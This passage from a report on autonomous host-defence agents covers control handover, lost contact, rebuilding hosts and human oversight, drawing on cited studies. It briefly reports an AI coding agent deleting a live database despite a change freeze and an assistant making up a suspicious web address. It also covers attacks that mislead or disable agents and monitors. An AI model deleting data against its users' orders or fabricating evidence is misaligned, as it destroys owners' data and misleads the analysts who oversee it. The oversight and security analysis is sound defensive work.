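An attacker who can imitate the controller gains all the controller's powers, so the host must authenticate every order. If the agent does this inside the operating system, malware in the kernel can discard genuine orders or replace the key that the agent uses to check them. A small component outside the operating system, such as part of a hypervisor or a separate chip, should hold the controller's public key, check the signatures, and control which orders reach the host.

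An attacker could replay an old, validly signed order to disconnect the host, so each order should include a new random number from the host, like the challenge in an attestation. The order should also name the host, list the permitted actions and have an expiry time. If the host's clock is unreliable, the enforcer can measure the time since it issued the random number.

The controller needs proof of the host's identity as well. Otherwise, malware could direct outside help to a decoy that appears healthy while the real host remains under attack. An attestation can identify the device, but the measurements in it may date from before the attack.

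None of this helps if an attacker takes over the controller itself, because the attacker could then sign hostile orders to every host it serves. Owners can limit the damage by giving each controller authority over only some of the hosts. They can also require a second signature, from a separate system or person, for destructive orders such as erasing a disk. Requiring a second signature slows a genuine rescue, so it suits erasing a server better than stopping a single program.

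### One holder of authority at a time

Kott and colleagues describe how an agent and its command node might handle a single decision. The agent tests a suspicious program in a sandbox and asks the node whether to delete it. If an authenticated answer arrives, the agent checks whether it has the necessary permissions and either agrees or explains why it cannot comply. If it agrees, it looks for services that depend on the program, carries out the order and reports the result. If no answer comes, the agent decides on its own.

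An answer that arrives after the agent has decided what to do about a suspicious program no longer fits the situation, because the program may be gone or the agent may be using it to observe the intruder. Late orders are less dangerous if each one states which question it answers and what condition it expects the host to be in. If that condition has changed, the agent should report what it has done and wait for a new order.

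Longer rescues can cause more serious conflicts. An agent might isolate the host, cutting off the controller that is repairing it. It might quarantine the controller's repair tool, as antivirus products did with Kaseya's Datto software. Or the controller might want to leave an intruder active for an hour to learn its aims, while the agent's rules require it to stop the intruder at once.

The simplest remedy is for the enforcer to give only one party at a time authority over disruptive actions. When the controller takes over, the enforcer sends it a list of the actions in progress and how to undo them. The enforcer then rejects new disruptive actions by the agent, except for a few that the controller has approved in advance, such as stopping a program that is rapidly encrypting files. The list should come from the enforcer's own records, since a captured agent could supply a false one.

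The agent may still have a good reason to object to an order. A remote controller might order a restart of the steering computer without knowing that the car is moving. The enforcer should refuse that order until the car has stopped, whoever signed it. Designers have to keep the list of such refusals short, because malware could try to fake the conditions that trigger them.

Authority can also be split by type of decision. *Intrusion Tolerance for Networked Systems through Two-Level Feedback Control* (Hammar and Stadler, 2024) describes TOLERANCE, a system for services that run as identical copies on different machines. Each machine has a local controller that uses intrusion alerts to estimate the probability that its copy is compromised, and replaces the copy when that probability is too high. A central controller decides when to add machines or remove crashed ones. Because the two levels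 make different decisions, their orders are unlikely to conflict.

The researchers tested the system with ten types of intrusion. Starting with three machines, it began recovery about 86 seconds after a compromise on average and kept the service available 99 per cent of the time. A system that replaced every copy at fixed 15-minute intervals took about six minutes to begin recovery, and availability was 97 per cent. With no recovery, availability was 8 per cent.

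These results support quick local decisions under a slower central controller, but the tests favoured the defence because the controllers ran in a protected area that the attacker could not enter. Hammar and Stadler also acknowledge that an attacker could provoke needless replacements by generating many false alerts.

### Returning control to the agent

Before returning control, the controller needs evidence that the malware is gone, that the agent is intact and that the agent's telemetry is accurate. The absence of alarms is not enough, because a disabled agent raises none. Harmless test events can help check the telemetry.

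The agent also needs a record of what the controller changed. Without it, the agent may mistake new accounts, altered settings and repair tools for signs of an intrusion and undo the repair. The controller should discard or review anything the agent learned during the attack, because the attacker may have manipulated what it learned.

It is safer to return authority in stages, starting with the advisory and reversible states that Kang and colleagues propose. The agent could regain its other powers after a period without serious errors. If the connection is likely to fail before then, the controller must choose between returning more authority early and leaving the host in a safe state.

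### When contact is lost

The connection may fail while the controller is in charge. If the controller keeps its authority indefinitely, nothing can defend the host. But a brief interruption could leave both the controller and the agent acting as if they were in charge if authority returns to the agent immediately.

A time limit can resolve this. The enforcer might grant the controller authority for 60 seconds at a time, renewable with a signed message. If no renewal arrives, authority passes to the agent, unless the agent has failed its checks, in which case the host enters a safe state. Unless the controller has received confirmation of the renewal, it must treat its authority as expired slightly before the 60 seconds are up, to allow for clock errors.

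Repairs also need protection against interruption. If the controller removes the old agent before sending the new one, a lost connection leaves the host with no agent. The controller should send the complete replacement first, let the enforcer verify it, and only then order the swap.

An AICA agent that loses contact for a long time carries on and makes its own decisions. Lazarus, a system designed for small, cheap devices such as sensors, instead eventually forces the device to restart (Huber, Hristozov and colleagues, 2020, *The Lazarus Effect*). Its timer runs in a part of the processor that ordinary software cannot change. A central server, the hub, can postpone the restart by sending a signed ticket that contains a random number from the device. Malware cannot forge these tickets, so the hub can force a restart by withholding them if it suspects that the device is infected.

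Malware could try to avoid the restart by putting the device into a deep sleep in which the timer stops. It could also ruin the device's storage by writing to it too often. Lazarus prevents both by making software request these operations through the protected part of the processor, which blocks dangerous requests.

This approach assumes that attackers can block the connection for only a limited time. After a restart, a device needs another signed ticket to resume normal work. It may have fetched one in advance, but each of these tickets allows only one start. An enemy who jams a vehicle's radio for long enough could therefore shut down every device that depends on a distant hub.

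A longer timer makes this less likely but gives malware more time. If the vehicle may have to keep radio silence for six hours, the timer must run longer than that, and malware could control the device for most of that period. Putting the hub on a separate, protected computer in the vehicle would allow a timer of a few minutes. The crew would then depend on that computer, which would need its own way to detect infections because Huber and colleagues leave detection to other systems.

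The best response to lost contact depends on what happens if the host stops:

| Host | Response to a long loss of contact | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Moving vehicle | Keep essential controls running and let the agent take a short list of actions | Malware may keep running too |
| Office server | Isolate the server if there are also signs of an attack | An attacker may interrupt the service by faking those signs |
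| Replaceable sensor | Restart and wait for the hub | Jamming may disable many sensors at once |

Owners have to decide before an attack how the agent will respond if its connection fails. They should assume that the attacker knows this response and can choose when the connection fails.

### Rebuilding the host from a trusted copy

If malware has reached the kernel, rescuers can rarely be sure they have found every change it made, so replacing all the software is often safer than removing the malware piece by piece. The replacement must begin outside the infected system, because the malware could interfere with an installer that runs under its control.

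When a Lazarus device restarts, it first runs a small recovery program that ordinary software cannot alter. If an update is waiting in storage, the program checks its signature and version before installing it. If the device has no authorised software, it downloads a clean copy from the hub. The download program processes data from the internet, so an attacker may be able to exploit a flaw in it. Lazarus therefore treats the download program as untrusted and does not let it change the recovery program.

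A rebuild has to use a package that the owners prepared and signed before the attack. Blue-17 instead overwrites its neighbour with a copy of itself, even though malware has just entered the device Blue-17 is running on. De Lucia and colleagues describe the copy as pristine, but Blue-17 has no independent proof that it is.

An isolated host needs such a package in protected local storage. Even a connected host may take too long to download one. The Lazarus prototype could receive about 14 kilobytes a second, enough to fill its 640 kilobytes of storage in about 46 seconds. A 20-gigabyte copy of an office server would take about 27 minutes to download at 100 megabits a second.

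Stored copies become outdated and may still contain the flaw that let the attacker in. Whoever restores the host should patch that flaw or block the route the attacker used before reconnecting it. TOLERANCE instead replaces a compromised copy with one chosen at random from ten versions that have different software and weaknesses. The attacker may then need a new method, but the owners have to maintain all ten versions.

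New software does not repair damaged data or cancel stolen passwords. TOLERANCE restores a copy's data from several other copies that agree. A single host has only its backups, some of which may have been made after the intrusion. The people restoring the host have to choose a backup from before the first sign of the attack, accept the loss of later work, and replace every password and key the malware could have read.

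Rebuilding also interrupts the host's work, so an attacker may try to trigger it repeatedly. If each rebuild takes two minutes and the attacker can cause one every ten minutes, the host is unavailable for a fifth of the time. TOLERANCE limits how many copies may recover at once, so the service keeps running while some are offline. A single host can only limit how often it rebuilds. Once it reaches that limit, it should keep its essential functions in a safe state until someone finds out how the attacker is getting back in or causing the false alarms.

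## Full autonomy and human supervision compared by how they fail

Outside controllers step in when an agent is losing. People can also take part in its ordinary decisions, and owners have three main ways to arrange this:

- With approval before action, the agent proposes a response and waits for a person to accept it (a human in the loop).
- With supervision, the agent acts at once while a person watches and can stop or reverse the action (a human on the loop).
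- With control in advance, people set the agent's goals and rules before an attack and leave each response to the agent.

Suppose the agent has detected the program that came with the invoice. Under approval, it asks an analyst whether to stop the program. Under supervision, it stops the program and tells the analyst, who can restart it. Under control in advance, it stops the program because its owners' rules already allow it to stop unknown programs that read saved passwords, and a person may review the case later. For a host agent, full autonomy means control in advance, since its owners still decide what it is for and what it must never do.

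Ghanem (2026) points out in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* that many arguments about human oversight go wrong because one side means approval and the other means supervision. He also warns that one arrangement tends to drift into another. People who approve hundreds of correct proposals stop checking them, and managers eventually remove an approval step that seems only to cause delay. An agent that officially needs approval may therefore be working almost unsupervised.

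### The case against intervening during an attack

Kott, who developed this argument with Ligo and Linkov, argues that intervening while the agent is responding may increase the harm, though he accepts that people naturally want to supervise a risky machine. He compares this to a passenger grabbing the wheel of a self-driving car when a pedestrian suddenly appears in the street. He thinks the passenger should leave the wheel alone, because someone who owns such a car drives less than before and is probably less alert and less capable than the system.

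Kott thinks people are at an even greater disadvantage in cyber defence than in driving. Engineers designed cars for human drivers, but hardly anything about network traffic or running programs suits human abilities, because there is too much information and events are over too quickly.

Interrupting a half-finished response is also dangerous. An agent might disconnect a server to stop a data theft before removing the malware. A supervisor who sees only an outage might then reconnect the server, and the theft would resume.

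Kott wants people to shape the agent before and between incidents instead. Before deployment, designers set its goals, choose how it makes decisions, select its training examples and test its behaviour. Supervisors later study what it did and adjust its goals and limits while it keeps running. If it wrongly stopped the payroll program during an attack, they would change its rules afterwards rather than try to override it at the time.

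### Where the car analogy breaks down

Many intrusions last for weeks, whereas a collision is over in seconds. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that in the cases Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigated in 2025, intruders went undetected for a median of 14 days, and for a median of 122 days in espionage cases. Waiting 20 minutes for approval adds almost nothing to an intrusion of that length. Supervisors could also change the agent's rules many times during such an intrusion, which blurs Kott's distinction between intervening during an incident and adjusting the agent between incidents.

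A car also has no opponent who practises on a copy of it to find out what confuses its controller. Kang and colleagues recognise this limit of the comparison and add that attackers may target the logs and safety checks too. A weakness that might cause a rare accident on the road can, in a security agent, be exploited on every host. Attackers can deceive human analysts as well, but they cannot rehearse on a copy of the analyst on duty.

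The Information Security Forum uses the same comparison to argue for human oversight, asking who would put their family in a driverless car without a steering wheel or brake pedal. Both sides can use the comparison because it doesn't settle their disagreement over whether people improve a security agent's decisions.

### What people know that the agent does not

The most detailed recent evidence comes from *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026), which describes 14 months of fieldwork in the security centre of a large university. Two of the researchers worked there as analysts and built an assistant around a language model. The assistant gathers evidence about an alert, drafts a report and recommends a response, but it can't change anything on the network. In the last four months of the fieldwork, six experienced analysts used it on 108 alerts they chose.

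The analysts kept some or all of the draft text in 98 cases but agreed with the assistant's verdict in 72. In 34 cases they deleted the action it recommended, twice because the action had already been taken. If the assistant had been able to act alone, it would have acted against the analysts' judgement in roughly 30 per cent of cases.

Many of the disagreements arose because the analysts had local knowledge that the assistant lacked. The assistant was unsure about 15 alerts for Cloudflare tunnels, which make a service on a private computer reachable from the internet. The analysts closed all 15 as harmless because students often set up such tunnels on their own devices. The assistant could not have learned this from any of its tools. Relying on it is also risky, because an attacker who knew it could use a tunnel and expect the analysts to ignore it.

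In another case, the assistant named a suspicious web address that appeared neither in the alert nor in any of its searches. It had made the address up, and an analyst discovered this only by asking where it came from.

Nobody independently checked whether the analysts were right. They removed actions from the recommendations but never added any, so the study is better evidence that people prevent needless actions than that they catch attacks the AI has missed.

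People can also catch some kinds of manipulation that an agent cannot. If a forged log entry states that an administrator approved a program, an analyst can call the administrator. This protection disappears if the analyst reads only the agent's summary, which may repeat the false claim. Analysts at the university barely used the assistant until the researchers added screenshots of the original sources to its reports. In the last four weeks of the study, they used it on almost half their alerts.

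### The chance of acting in time

A supervisor is useful only if they can act before the damage is done. Kang and colleagues propose measuring this as an intervention probability:

P_int(s, t) = Pr(a qualified person overrides the agent within time τ | s, t)

Here s is the agent's control state, such as advisory or reversible, t is the moment, and τ is the time available. Owners can estimate the probability from records of how quickly staff acknowledge requests, how often the override channel works, and who is on call.

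Suppose response times follow an exponential distribution with a mean of m minutes. The probability is then:

P_int = 1 − e^(−τ/m)

If human response times follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 15 minutes, a person acts in time in 28 per cent of five-minute attacks and 98 per cent of one-hour attacks. This distribution overstates how often people can stop short attacks, because it includes some responses within seconds. If nobody can understand the evidence in less than five minutes, the true figure for a five-minute attack is zero.

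The average response time can also mislead, because attackers choose when to strike. If an office's analysts take an average of 15 minutes to respond during a 40-hour working week and three hours at other times, they would stop about 45 per cent of one-hour attacks that came at random times during the week. An attacker who waits until working hours end would face only a 28 per cent chance of being stopped.

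Kang and colleagues' example audit requires 95 per cent of overrides to happen within the time limit. A team whose response times are exponentially distributed with a mean of 15 minutes could pass only if the limit were at least 45 minutes. In their scheme, the organisation that deployed the agent also bears more responsibility when the probability of intervention is low. Naming a supervisor who has no realistic chance of acting therefore doesn't protect the organisation from blame.

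### How fast attackers and analysts work

Security companies often report breakout time, which CrowdStrike (2026) defines as the period between an intruder's first access and the move to another system. Among the criminal intrusions it observed in 2025, the average was 29 minutes and the fastest took 27 seconds. In one intrusion, data theft began within four minutes, as CrowdStrike also reports. For the team with a 15-minute mean, the chances of acting in time would be:

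| Time available | Chance that a person acts in time |
|---|---|
| 27 seconds | 3% |
| 4 minutes | 23% |
| 29 minutes | 86% |

The figure for 29 minutes overestimates how often the analysts would act first, because many breakouts are faster than average. If breakout times were also exponential, with a mean of 29 minutes, the analysts would act first in about 66 per cent of cases, or 29/(29 + 15). Even this lower estimate assumes that an alarm is raised at the moment of entry.

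Some criminals specialise in breaking in and then pass their access to another group, which may steal data or install ransomware. According to Kutscher's report, the median time before this transfer fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. That figure covers only the time before the transfer, not the time the second group takes to do damage. The first group now often installs the second group's tools during the break-in, which removes a pause that defenders could once use to clean up.

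Both companies have an interest in these figures. CrowdStrike sells automated protection, which fast attacks make more attractive. Mandiant sells investigations, so its sample leaves out intrusions that organisations handled without it. Their figures still show how widely attacks differ in speed. An article from the Irregular Warfare Initiative argues that the most advanced state attackers depend more on creativity and deception than on speed, and that attackers give up speed when people guide their operations.

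Analysts' response times are harder to find. In the university study, the three busiest analysts took median times of 7.6, 9.9 and 20.6 minutes to close an alert with the assistant's help. These times include interruptions but not the wait before an analyst opened the alert. Banstola and colleagues estimate that the assistant saved 30 to 50 per cent of the time, but this relies on the analysts' own estimates of how long they took without it.

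The longest delays come from intrusions going unnoticed. *CORTEX* (2025) cites an IBM estimate that organisations take 241 days to identify and contain a breach. Faster approval would do little to shorten that time, because nobody can approve a response to an intrusion that neither the agent nor the staff have noticed.

### Too many alerts

A large company's security centre may receive over 17,000 alerts a week, and more than half may be false, according to figures cited in *Cutting the Fuse* (2025). If each alert took ten minutes to review, the work would take about 2,830 hours a week, or 71 full-time analysts. Few organisations could afford that many, so analysts have to skip or rush through alerts. Requiring a person to approve every response would add to this workload.

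An attacker can delay human review by flooding the queue with false requests. Suppose there are two analysts, each request takes one of them ten minutes, and the attacker triggers 100 false requests before the real attack. The request about the real attack then waits more than eight hours. The agent can move urgent requests to the front, but the attacker may be able to make the false ones look urgent too.

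AI assistance reduces the workload. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) describes a Microsoft trial in which 149 novices worked about 26 per cent faster and 7 per cent more accurately with the company's assistant. Microsoft was evaluating its own product, and the trial was not blinded.

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) describes a more informative trial, also from Microsoft, in which 167 professional analysts each judged 25 emails that employees had reported as suspicious. One group worked without help, and another saw the agent's verdicts and explanations. A third received the emails in the agent's order without knowing that AI was involved. The agent had judged every original email correctly, so Bono altered some verdicts to see whether the analysts would notice mistakes.

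If the agent closed the emails it considered harmless and analysts read only the rest, they found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as analysts without help. In a less favourable calculation, with a less accurate agent and more malicious emails, the figure was 3.1. In both cases, about 83 per cent of the gain came from reading fewer emails.

### Too much trust in the agent

The main danger of this arrangement is that analysts may miss attacks the agent has wrongly cleared. In the same trial, when the agent judged a malicious email harmless, analysts who saw its verdict missed the attack 46 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for analysts without help. When it flagged a harmless email as malicious, the two groups performed about equally.

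Bono concludes that people add little by checking emails the agent has cleared, which supports the way Microsoft's product already works. But the analysts who saw the agent's wrong verdicts still caught 54 per cent of them, and automatic closing would let all of these mistakes through. Whether checking is worth the analysts' time depends on how often the agent makes such mistakes and how much harm each one does.

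Ghanem proposes a ratio, ρ, to measure how far a checker has lost independence from the system it checks. It is the share of errors that get past both, divided by the share that would get past both if their mistakes were independent. He devised it for AI that writes and tests software, but it also suits Bono's results. Suppose the agent wrongly clears 5 per cent of malicious emails. If analysts independently miss 17 per cent of those, 0.85 per cent of all malicious emails get past both. If the agent's verdict raises the analysts' miss rate to 46 per cent, 2.3 per cent get past both, so ρ is about 2.7.

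Other experiments suggest that people differ in how readily they follow bad advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at West Point, the US military academy, followed wrong AI advice on easy identification tasks in an estimated 8.3 per cent of cases, compared with 18.2 per cent for the general public. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes if doing so took extra effort or if they viewed AI favourably. Neither experiment tested security analysts, but the second suggests that rejecting an agent's proposal should be as easy as accepting it.

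Explanations alone may not solve the problem. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) cites a security tool that explained its conclusions but saw little use and did not make analysts more accurate. Ghanem recommends that analysts record their own judgement before they see the agent's. He also recommends planting known errors to test whether analysts are still paying attention, and having them practise without the agent so they can take over when it fails.

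### What has changed since the Cyber Grand Challenge

In 2016 the American military research agency DARPA held the Cyber Grand Challenge, in which automated systems found, exploited and repaired software flaws without human help. The winner then competed against human teams in a hacking contest at the DEF CON conference and finished last. The result was a fair measure of the technology at the time but is very weak evidence about AI today.

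In the final of DARPA's 2025 AI Cyber Challenge, automated systems found 54 of the 63 flaws the organisers had created for the contest and produced acceptable repairs for 68 per cent of those they found. They also discovered 18 previously unknown flaws in real open-source software and repaired 11, at an average cost of about $152 per task. Since then, AI agents have done most of the tactical work in an espionage campaign and broken into Hugging Face.

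The 2025 systems had time to study source code, and no intruder was on the same machine trying to mislead them or switch them off. Their success removes an old reason to doubt AI's technical skill, but it is much weaker evidence that a host agent would recognise an approved migration or resist an attacker who had practised on a copy of that agent.

Ko (2020), in *Cyber Autonomy*, drew on the 2016 contest to argue that only full autonomy could cope with the scale of the problem. One laboratory was registering more than 350,000 new malicious or unwanted programs a day, while organisations took an average of 39 days to patch a vulnerable system. But Ko's version of full autonomy is a partnership in which people choose the strategy and software carries it out, which in practice is close to Kott's control in advance.

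### How each arrangement fails

| Failure | Approval before action | Supervision with a power to stop | Control in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed attack | Analysts may find it themselves, but may also dismiss a real alert | The supervisor watches what the agent does and may overlook what it ignores | Nobody may notice until a later review |
| Wrong action | A person can prevent it if they have the context and check carefully | It happens, but may be brief | It continues until the agent or its owners correct it |
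| Late action | Common, because every response waits | Uncommon, unless the supervisor stops a correct action | Least common |
| Manipulation | The attacker must mislead the agent and the person, though one false report may do both | The attacker misleads the agent and has until the supervisor notices | Misleading the agent is enough, and the attacker can repeat it |
| Loss of contact | The agent cannot get approval | The agent acts, but nobody can stop it | The agent continues under rules that may be out of date |
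| Compromised supervisor account | The attacker approves harmful actions and rejects useful ones | The attacker halts the agent or reverses its work | The attacker rewrites the rules, and the change lasts |
| Same error on many hosts | A person may notice the pattern, or approve all the requests together | Many hosts may act before anyone stops them | Every host repeats the error until someone changes the rules |

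If an attacker cuts the connection, people can no longer approve or supervise the agent's actions, and only the controls they set in advance remain. Owners who choose approval or supervision therefore still need separate rules for periods without contact.

CSET's requirements for autonomous cyber defence include the ability to redirect or stop the system. Kang and colleagues want at least two independent ways to halt an agent, so that staff can still stop it if one fails. But each also gives an attacker with a compromised account another way to switch off the defence. Halting the agent should therefore leave existing blocks in place, and releasing them should require separate permission. Changes to the agent's rules are seldom urgent, so owners can require approval from two people and a delay before the changes take effect.

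A delay also helps contain repeated errors. If a new rule goes to ten hosts before it goes to 10,000, staff may notice a mistake before it spreads. Some actions are too dangerous for an agent to take alone, even with a delay. In one of Kang and colleagues' imagined incidents, an agent locks out many users, and the reviewers respond by removing its authority to revoke credentials across the whole organisation without a person involved.

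A second AI could supervise the agent at machine speed, but it may make the same mistakes. Ghanem cites a study in which a majority vote among five models improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if their errors had been independent. Models from different companies can share errors because they train on much of the same public material. Ordinary software with fixed checks doesn't have this weakness, but it can enforce only the rules people thought to write.

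Those rules also need enforcement outside the agent. In 2025 an AI coding agent deleted a company's live database even though its users had declared a freeze on changes. The data survived because the platform had kept a copy. The platform's operator responded by separating live data from test data and improving recovery. These measures protect data better than another instruction to the agent would.

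### Matching the arrangement to the action

Ghanem would decide how much autonomy to allow separately for each action. His criteria are how much harm a mistake would do, whether someone can undo it, how little time there is, whether an independent check exists, and how easily an attacker can influence the evidence. Applied to a host agent, they suggest roughly this division:

| Action | If damage comes within minutes | If damage takes hours or longer |
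|---|---|---|
| Collect more records or rank alerts | Control in advance | Control in advance |
| Block an address or slow a program for a limited time | Supervision | Supervision |
| Stop an unknown program or isolate a host, with tested restoration | Supervision | Approval, if staff can answer in time |
| Isolate a host without tested restoration | Only if the owners accepted the risk beforehand | Approval |
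| Delete important data or revoke credentials across the organisation | Not available to the agent | Approval by two people |
| Change the agent's rules or replace its model | People only | People only |

The agent seldom knows at the start how fast an attack will be, but a mild action can give a person more time to respond. If the agent slowed a program's file changes to a tenth of their normal speed, a five-minute encryption attack would take 50 minutes. With a mean response time of 15 minutes, the chance that a person acts before the attack finishes would rise from 28 to 96 per cent.

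For frequent, reversible actions, Ghanem expects that checking a sample afterwards will catch more errors than approving each action beforehand. A reviewer with an hour could spend six seconds on each of 600 actions or two minutes on each of 30. If 5 per cent of the actions are wrong, a random sample of 30 has about a 79 per cent chance of including at least one mistake. The prediction is still a hypothesis, and it applies to errors that recur, because checking afterwards cannot prevent a single disastrous action.

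Owners also need evidence before they give an agent more freedom. ISACA, a professional association for people who audit and manage computer systems, recommends starting in "shadow mode", in which staff measure how the agent's suggestions differ from an analyst's decisions, and then giving the agent conditional autonomy. A shadow-mode trial can reveal ordinary mistakes, but it will miss deliberate manipulation unless testers also simulate attacks.

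### What official guidance asks for

The most relevant official guidance is *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, which CISA (2026) announced on 1 May with the US National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It covers AI agents in general, including those used for security.

The agencies want a person to approve actions that are high-impact or hard to reverse. TechInformed reports that their examples include resetting systems, sending data out of the network and deleting critical records. If an agent asks to delete logs, the request should wait for a human reviewer. The agencies also recommend several independent monitoring systems to check the agent's reports against the system's own logs. Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance* adds that the agencies favour gradual deployment and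 strict limits on privileges.

The European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach to systems it classes as high-risk. According to Ghanem, people must be able to oversee such a system and intervene or halt it, and must be aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. These requirements apply to a security agent only if it is classed as high-risk.

Requiring human approval is more practical in an office with staff on call than in a vehicle with a jammed radio, where nobody can give it. Owners of isolated hosts would have to approve reversible actions in advance, and the agent would still have to wait for a person before deleting critical records.
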